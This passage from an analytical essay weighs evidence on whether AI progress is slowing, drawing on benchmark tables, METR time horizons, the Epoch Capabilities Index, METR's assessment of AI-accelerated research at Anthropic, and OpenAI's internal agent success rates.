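| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
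| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every comparison, so a larger pre-training run still improved results. But it was poor value, because OpenAI charged thirty times as much for input text as it did with GPT-4o, and o3-mini was much better at mathematics and programming. The November reports about Orion had been broadly right. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to software developers that July.

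GPT-5 followed in August 2025 to a cool reception. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" On launch day, a fault in the software that chose between a quick model and a reasoning model made GPT-5 seem worse than it was. Many people also compared it with o3, which was only four months old. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified looks like a small gain over o3's 69.1% but a large one over GPT-4o's 31%. When companies release models every few months, a single release will rarely bring a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even if progress is just as fast.

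GPT-5 was also a bad test of whether larger pre-training runs still improved models. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 and had put more of its effort into the later stages of training.

GPT-5 scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-2 when it was released, and the best commercial models passed 90% within about a year, which answers Newport's question.

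### From more text to more practice

OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, two months before the reports about Orion. So the next thing Sutskever said everyone was looking for was already partly in use.

Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* explains that the text used in pre-training contains few good examples of reasoning and planning. People tend to publish the finished proof and throw away the false starts, so more text of the same kind does little to help. Reinforcement learning helps to fill this gap because the model learns from its own successful attempts.

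DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the clearest demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a pre-trained model and trained it further by reinforcement learning alone, without sample solutions written by people. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on its code. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

This works only if some attempts succeed. Suppose a model gets 64 tries at a problem. If each try has a 5% chance of success, there is a 96% chance that at least one will pass and give the training something to reinforce. If each has a 0.01% chance, that falls to 0.6%, and the model will usually learn nothing from the problem. Better pre-training can raise the chance of a first success, so it matters even when its direct effect on test scores is small.

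Longer reasoning helps in the same way. A model that can notice a mistake and try another approach succeeds more often, which provides more successful attempts for the next round of training. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, told an audience in 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules, so extra thinking time probably substitutes for much less scaling elsewhere.

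Returns diminish here too. *Obsolete* noted that OpenAI's chart for o1 showed accuracy rising in a roughly straight line only because the compute axis was logarithmic, and that OpenAI had left the amounts off that axis. Each equal gain in accuracy required several times as much compute as the one before. *Obsolete* still expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly than in the previous twelve years.

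### Whether the shift refutes Marcus or vindicates him

Marcus counts reasoning models as support for his case because he had said that developers would need new techniques. He is right as far as he is disputing the view that AI needed only larger pre-training runs. Some influential people held that view or something close to it, and Sutskever's change of mind was a real concession.

His claim that the new techniques are symbolic is less convincing. He cites DeepSeek's "rule-based reward system", but that program is outside the network and only checks its answers. Engineers training image classifiers in 2012 also used an ordinary program to compare the output with the right label, and nobody called those classifiers hybrids. The tools and harnesses around current models are much better evidence for his claim, because they carry out symbolic steps while the system is running.

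His essay's title, however, referred to deep learning, and reasoning models are deep learning models. Back-propagation still adjusts their weights, and more compute still improves them. Responding to the November reports, the Centre for Future Generations concluded that compute might remain as important as before but be used differently.

This creates a problem for the sceptical argument, because "the same methods" must have the same meaning in premises (3) and (5). Premise (3) requires a meaning broad enough to cover both a 2012 image classifier and a 2026 reasoning model. Premise (5) is that progress from these methods is levelling off. If reasoning models use the same methods, their gains count against (5). If they use a new method, (5) may be true of the old one, but (3) is false of the systems people care about.

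The warnings about errors proved more accurate than the warnings about pace. According to The Decoder's report on Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, while a leading model read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time. The coding figure needs some caution because the test has known defects. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* describes the same edition as finding that coding scores came close to human level, a weaker claim. It adds that agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, still failed about one task in three.

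### The supply of text

The current case for limits starts with the supply of human-written text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing as they had, developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

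LeCun's typical figure of 30 trillion tokens is a tenth of that stock. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, a developer starting from there would use up the rest in about two and a half years. The estimate of the stock has a wide range, but at the same rate of growth, 1,000 trillion tokens would last only about 16 months longer than 300 trillion.

In a 2022 version of the estimate, the researchers predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. They moved the date later partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be good training material, and because models can usefully train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text.

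It is hard to tell whether the shortage has arrived. Sutskever said in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data", and other leading researchers have said the same. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they train their largest models on, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data, which is text generated by models, can replace human text in pre-training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well only when they were small or had a narrow task.

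Reinforcement learning is a stronger answer to a shortage of text, because a model's successful attempts can contain correct solutions that nobody has written down. But the attempts have to be graded, and no program can reliably grade a legal argument or a business plan. The shortage may therefore slow progress in some abilities and hardly affect others.

### The cost of the largest models

AI developers may run short of money before they run short of text. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the billions of dollars. Only five companies have been able to spend that much, and three of them have achieved little with it. It attributes part of the recent pace to resources that already existed and can be used up only once, such as chip factories that could switch from gaming graphics chips to AI chips, and huge amounts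 of digital text.

If a leading model costs $2 billion and that cost multiplies by 2.5 each year, a leading model would cost about $195 billion after five years and more than $1 trillion after seven. In 2024, Brown asked whether anyone would train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that scaling breaks down at some point.

The supply of compute has kept growing so far. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Second Thoughts says it has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would give only a 100- to 200-fold increase by mid-2026, so the two figures must measure different things. Either rate is too fast to last for decades.

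Efficiency is the best reply to the argument from cost. OLMo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion weights, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. Stanford HAI credits this to better selection and cleaning of the training data. The comparison probably overstates the saving, because small models often catch up on familiar benchmarks before they catch up in general. But it shows that the price of a given level of ability can fall quickly while the price of the best model keeps rising.

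### The AI100 report of November 2026

The most authoritative recent statement that scaling faces limits is in *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, a report by the 2026 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Stanford runs the study, which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired the 2026 panel, whose twelve members included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

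Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the study's twelve main conclusions. The first is that building systems with ever more compute and data produced the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints". The panel says this is shifting frontier research towards reasoning and towards compute used when a model answers.

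Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The panel's twelfth conclusion is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The panel thus expects limits on scaling but leaves open whether AI progress as a whole will slow, though the headline could easily be read as announcing a general plateau.

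This also explains how the AI Index, from the same Stanford institute in the same year, could support the opposite headline. Mint sums up its message as "AI isn’t plateauing. Instead, it’s accelerating." The Index described what AI systems could do, while the AI100 panel described what developers put into them. Inputs can become scarce well before results slow down, especially if developers learn to use them better.

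The difficulty with the AI100 panel's expectation is that the new approach needs more compute. Giving a model more time to reason eases the shortage of text, but it uses extra compute for every question. Reinforcement learning also needs a great deal, because the model has to generate every attempt in full. If compute is a tighter constraint than text, it will limit the new approach too.

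## How fast measured capabilities are improving

The slowdown that premise (5) requires would appear as smaller yearly gains on a scale whose top is still far away. Single benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-2, rarely last long enough to provide such a scale. To build longer scales, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, while METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

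### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Suppose one model has a score only on an easy test from 2023 and another only on a hard test from 2026. Their percentages are not directly comparable. But if a third model has scores on both tests, the gap between its scores indicates how much harder the second test is, and we can use that to compare the first two models. Examination boards can compare pupils who sat different papers in much the same way.

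The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score in this way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counted 37 benchmarks in it in spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index that covers only mathematics:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When a is 1, this is the ordinary logistic curve. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of a that best fit all the recorded answers.

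For example, let a be 1 and the easy test's difficulty be 0. A model that scores 50% on the easy test has an ability of 0. A second model scores 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, so its ability is about 3 and the hard test's difficulty is about 4. A third model that scores 73% on the hard test therefore has an ability of about 5, which is about five units above the first model, although the two have no test in common.

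The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two. A five-point gain near the bottom equals one near the top only if the formula is right. The index can keep rising as long as researchers add benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This implies that it rose by about 8 points a year earlier. The reports about Orion's disappointing results therefore came out about seven months after the index began to rise faster.

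The faster pace seems to have continued into 2026. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came out eight months after GPT-5. That would be a rise of about 16 points a year, though he says the estimate was probably slightly too high.

### Eight curves fitted to four measures

Noise can easily look like a bend in a graph, so in April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added more data and repeated the test. A curve that bends only to follow noise usually predicts badly.

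They did this for four measures: the ECI, the mathematics index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. For the first three, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the comparison supports a speed-up but doesn't establish an exact growth rate.

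Most of the eight curves could not bend downwards to fit a plateau, but the pair of lines could. If reasoning models had been improving more slowly than their predecessors, the second line would have been flatter than the first.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted the results best, which means steady progress with no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in the rate of progress.

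The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. The three measures also overlap. Todd's best guess is that progress on hard mathematics largely drives the upper end of the ECI. If so, the ECI's agreement with the mathematics index is not independent confirmation.

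The comparison doesn't identify the cause either. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computation per answer, so the two lines separate models from before and after all these changes.

### From human working time to a time horizon

For its measure, METR has skilled programmers attempt each task and records how long they need. One task is to write software that processes payments and catches duplicates across time zones and currencies. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that experts needed an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes for it, and that METR's first study contained 107 problems in software and programming.

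A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR scores the results. Short tasks usually succeed more often than long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and s is how steeply the probability of success falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. It describes how long the task takes a person, though the model may finish it in minutes.

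The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two values make s about 0.4. With that s, the curve predicts a 71% chance of success on a task that takes a person one hour and a 30% chance on one that takes twenty hours.

A task's difficulty evidently depends on more than its length. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is nearly eleven times the 80% horizon. The model must fail some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with their length, while completing some much longer ones.

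Marcus praised the care METR had put into the tasks but thought the premise was flawed. He objected to measuring a problem's difficulty by how long it takes people, and a system's quality by the problems it gets right half the time. He has a point about what the number means, since models that could do programming tasks that take people hours failed many of BabyVision's simple puzzles. A twelve-hour horizon therefore applies to software tasks like METR's, not to work in general.

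His objection is weaker against the trend, because METR applies the same measure to every model. But some increases in task length may still be harder to achieve than others. Todd mentions a common view that a system able to plan and correct itself through several weeks of work would need few new skills to work for several months. A commenter on his article disagreed, arguing that a junior programmer who can complete tasks of a few weeks cannot automatically direct a project lasting years.

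### Doubling times and their uncertainty

The newsletter Understanding AI gives rounded horizons for several leading models. The last column shows how quickly the horizon doubled between one row and the next.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
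| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

METR's own estimates use more models. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

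The value for any single model is much less certain than the trend. METR's upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, over four times the central estimate. A factor of four is two doublings, or seven months of progress at the recent pace. METR revised its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. For example, Todd gives about 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while Understanding AI gives 12.

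METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its current test has so few tasks that long that a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it therefore reported the horizon only as at least 16 hours. Todd had guessed about 40 hours from the model's other scores, but he says the longest task in the test takes a person about 30 hours. METR's test has begun to saturate, so it can't show whether horizons kept doubling as quickly after early 2026.

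Progress looks less dramatic at the 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as The Decoder reports for older models. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend at 50% success, but on or slightly below it at 80%. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thinks the 80% values hardly moved after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. Another commenter reports that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% values. So there is support at both success rates for a speed-up since 2024, but little support at 80% for a further one in early 2026.

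*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold at little extra cost. Once the share reaches half, the company can at most double it without buying more compute. Even if doubling times then returned to seven months, two years of the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would have been without it.

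### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public tests cannot show what companies have built but not released, so from 12 August to 29 October 2026 a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its assessment on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market debut.

TheZvi quotes METR's assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could study benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, code volume and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. But it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

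The evaluators were fairly independent. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of data and method gave different results.

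| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to earlier pace | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic's index, before METR added the newest unreleased models | 1.7 | TheZvi |
| Anthropic's index, with those models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | TheZvi |
| Range across different analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 | Lorica |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3–3) | TheZvi |

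The last row gives METR's judgement based on all its evidence, including non-public material. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks.

Much of the case depends on three recent models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the assessment calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training ended between July and October. TheZvi concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed.

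They cannot check much of the other evidence either. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

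The finding surprised the people who made it. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of part of the assessment, includes METR's reason for expecting otherwise. If returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast. Most of the team came to accept a doubling anyway, though some disagreement remained. Their acceptance of a result they hadn't expected counts somewhat in its favour, but it can't replace data that others could analyse.

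METR also listed ways its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic's index consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the estimate may give this too little weight.

### What made Anthropic faster

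METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without that assistance. METR thinks other causes had a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic employees told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and does little research entirely on its own.

#### Growing inputs

A rival explanation is that Anthropic is putting more resources into its models. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that the dates on the horizontal axis of a progress chart stand for several inputs that have been growing rapidly. *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics of METR's study similarly observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Others complained that the study lacked rigour, partly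 because of the redactions.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute can sustain a steady pace of improvement, but a change of pace requires a change in how fast some input grows. Training also accounts for only part of the compute a company buys. Anthropic uses compute for experiments and for running the AI agents that assist its researchers, so "AI assistance" and "more compute" may partly be the same cause.

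Even if growing inputs explain the whole speed-up, that supports diminishing returns and not a plateau.

#### Catching up with competitors

A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while, partly because others have shown what works. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Todd thought Anthropic might have caught up, since its models had previously lagged on the ECI. Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, but was about on trend on an estimated ECI scale. A commenter explained that both results used the same data from Anthropic, and that the second converted the scores to allow comparison with OpenAI and Google models. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend but not far ahead of the industry's.

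METR's lower figure of 1.4 fits this explanation. If the industry had been improving about a third faster than Anthropic before October 2025, a pace of 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate would be only about 1.4 times the industry's. But catching up can't easily explain all of the acceleration, because METR's figure is still above 1. The comparison may also understate the industry's acceleration, since outsiders have few scores for other companies' unreleased models.

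#### Help from AI

Whether AI assistance could double the pace depends on how productive it makes researchers, and how far progress depends on researchers at all. Better tools don't make a chip run an experiment faster. Todd estimated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress about 1.2 times. Both numbers fit a simple rule, used here only for illustration:

overall pace = old pace × (researcher productivity)^0.4

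By this rule, AI assistance would have to make researchers more than four times as productive to raise the overall pace 1.8 times. People who have studied this disagree on whether AI assistance makes researchers that much more productive.

| Estimate of researcher productivity | Multiple | Overall pace by the rule above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spring 2026 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
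| Thomas Kwa of METR, from code merged in the second quarter of 2026 | More than 2 | More than 1.3 |
| Anthropic's survey on Claude Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's informal staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.7 |

Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he got a multiple above two from every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. The multiple would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job, as it may well do.

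The staff figures are weaker evidence. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain could mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The article considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also considered the October polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company.

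METR's 80% figure therefore depends on evidence that Anthropic removed or on self-reports that METR distrusts. AI assistance probably caused a good part of the acceleration, since Anthropic now uses it so heavily, but the public evidence does not support so precise a figure.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson lists other possible explanations for the faster pace, including a one-time jump, a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning, and developers optimising for the metrics. A one-time jump would be easy to recognise later because progress would slow again, but a bias in the metrics could last for years, and exposing it would require tests outside mathematics and programming.

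METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam doubted that faster progress would lead to still faster progress. He calculated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

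### Level, rate and acceleration

The level that models have reached is the hardest of the three to interpret, because neither METR's time horizon nor the ECI score measures how close a system is to doing a whole job. A twelve-hour horizon on METR's tasks is a real achievement, but it requires only a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for finished work, and the same model may be much less capable with a picture or an ill-defined request. An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

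The evidence on the rate of improvement counts clearly against premise (5). The ECI rose at least as fast in early 2026 as it had since 2024, and even WeirdML V2, the measure that showed no acceleration, improved steadily. A critic can argue that these gains cost more each year or that they come mostly from tasks with checkable answers. Either may be true without the rate falling, and a critic who makes the second argument needs to show a plateau on other kinds of task.

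Several public measures support a speed-up in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. The evidence for another since October 2025 is considerably weaker. It comes mainly from Anthropic's partly secret data, and estimates of the acceleration range from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. Even if the lowest estimate is right and Anthropic's progress has hardly accelerated, it has not slowed.

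## How test results compare with real work

Most of the evidence for fast progress comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. Sceptics' strongest current argument is that AI's usefulness on ordinary, loosely specified work is rising much more slowly than its scores on such tasks. Outsiders had little data on this until 2026, when OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own staff give them.

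If a company gets little out of a model that does well on tests, the model may be worse at the company's work than the tests suggest. Or the staff may not have learned to use it, or something else may be holding up the job, such as a shortage of chips or a wait for a colleague's approval. Of these, only the model's poor performance would be a limit of deep learning.

### OpenAI's record of its own researchers

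OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) examines the tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents in the normal course of their work. An AI system, which OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, whereas METR records how long people actually take.

The success rates leave out every task whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 70. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably better specified than the rest, which would make the reported rate too high for the work that sceptics have in mind.

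In the September report, a task could count as successful even if a person had intervened. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of November, estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

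The rates vary greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the November report, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories that may overlap with the narrower ones.

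| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---:|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The lowest rate is for a kind of programming, even though models do very well on programming tests. This suggests that tests are easier only partly because their answers can be checked. A test problem also comes with the information needed to solve it, while code for a company's own systems has to fit a lot of other code and many unwritten decisions.

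Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but only for a single period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts of the work are becoming automated. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, a Czech article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says some Google employees doubt whether Argon's test scores match what it can do, especially at building websites and apps. Others think Google has caught up with its rivals.

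### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, uses these data to make the most detailed sceptical case. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

He compares these figures with what test scores would predict. Among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would be roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. The original version of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, overestimates the real figures by a factor of more than 100.

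The predicted horizons are extrapolations, but that does not explain the whole gap. Naam's version of METR's chart ends at about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is still 15 times his figure for OpenAI, though the two figures are for different companies' models.

A better explanation for much of the gap is that the two sides measure time differently. METR's task lengths are the times that generally skilled programmers need, and an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could be a 160-minute task on METR's scale. The gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 3-fold at OpenAI, and from 41-fold to about 4-fold at Google if its timings work the same way. Naam, who knows about this difference, correctly points out that the gaps are larger than tenfold, but at a doubling time of four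 months, the remaining gap amounts to only about seven or eight months of progress. However, ten is the top of the estimated range, and OpenAI says only that its times are what "a human" would take.

People may also delegate harder tasks as models improve. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for only part of this, since one two-hour task can be much harder than another. For example, agents might succeed at 30% of two-hour tasks in March, when all the delegated tasks are routine. By October, they might succeed at 60% of routine two-hour tasks and 30% of hard ones, with people delegating equal numbers of each. The measured success rate would rise only from 30% to 45%, even though success on routine tasks had doubled.

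The bias can also go the other way and make agents look more capable than they are, because researchers learn which tasks agents do well and may stop delegating the others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March.

An agent may fail because of a problem it didn't cause, such as a researcher's ambiguous or impossible request, or a broken tool. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes to allow for such failures, but he mentions no such adjustment for Google, so the two figures don't show that Google's agents are worse. The adjustment also removes some of what a sceptic wants to measure, because ambiguous requests are a normal part of office work, and a good employee notices them and asks what they mean.

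The estimated horizon also depends on the 80% standard. In October, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, so their 50% horizon must have been roughly two hours. Sixteen minutes and two hours can both be fair summaries of the same agents, depending on whether a manager wants to delegate work without checking it, which calls for the shorter figure, or can quickly spot and discard a failed attempt.

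### Research with no answer key

OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to delegate, so those tasks still exclude work that nobody would yet give to an agent. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment with such work. A team based at Princeton University asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. The team then gave each question to an agent, with thousands of dollars for computing and six days to write a paper. Because the researchers' papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

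The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Some of the directions the agents proposed had impressed them, but the agents soon abandoned these based on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they added caveats to the papers instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

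These are failures of judgement more than of programming, and they match OpenAI's account of its own agents. But the experiment had only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The team also ran the experiment before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the results are a baseline for later comparisons and don't show a trend.

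For work outside research, the closest large comparison is GDPval, OpenAI's collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing who had produced them. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons, about three times the share for the 2024 generation.

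GDPval tests models on producing the kinds of documents and spreadsheets that people make at work, but it gives them a full description of each task. Margondai and colleagues criticise the popular claim that models do such tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. The comparison includes only the cost of running the model and leaves out the time someone spends describing the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

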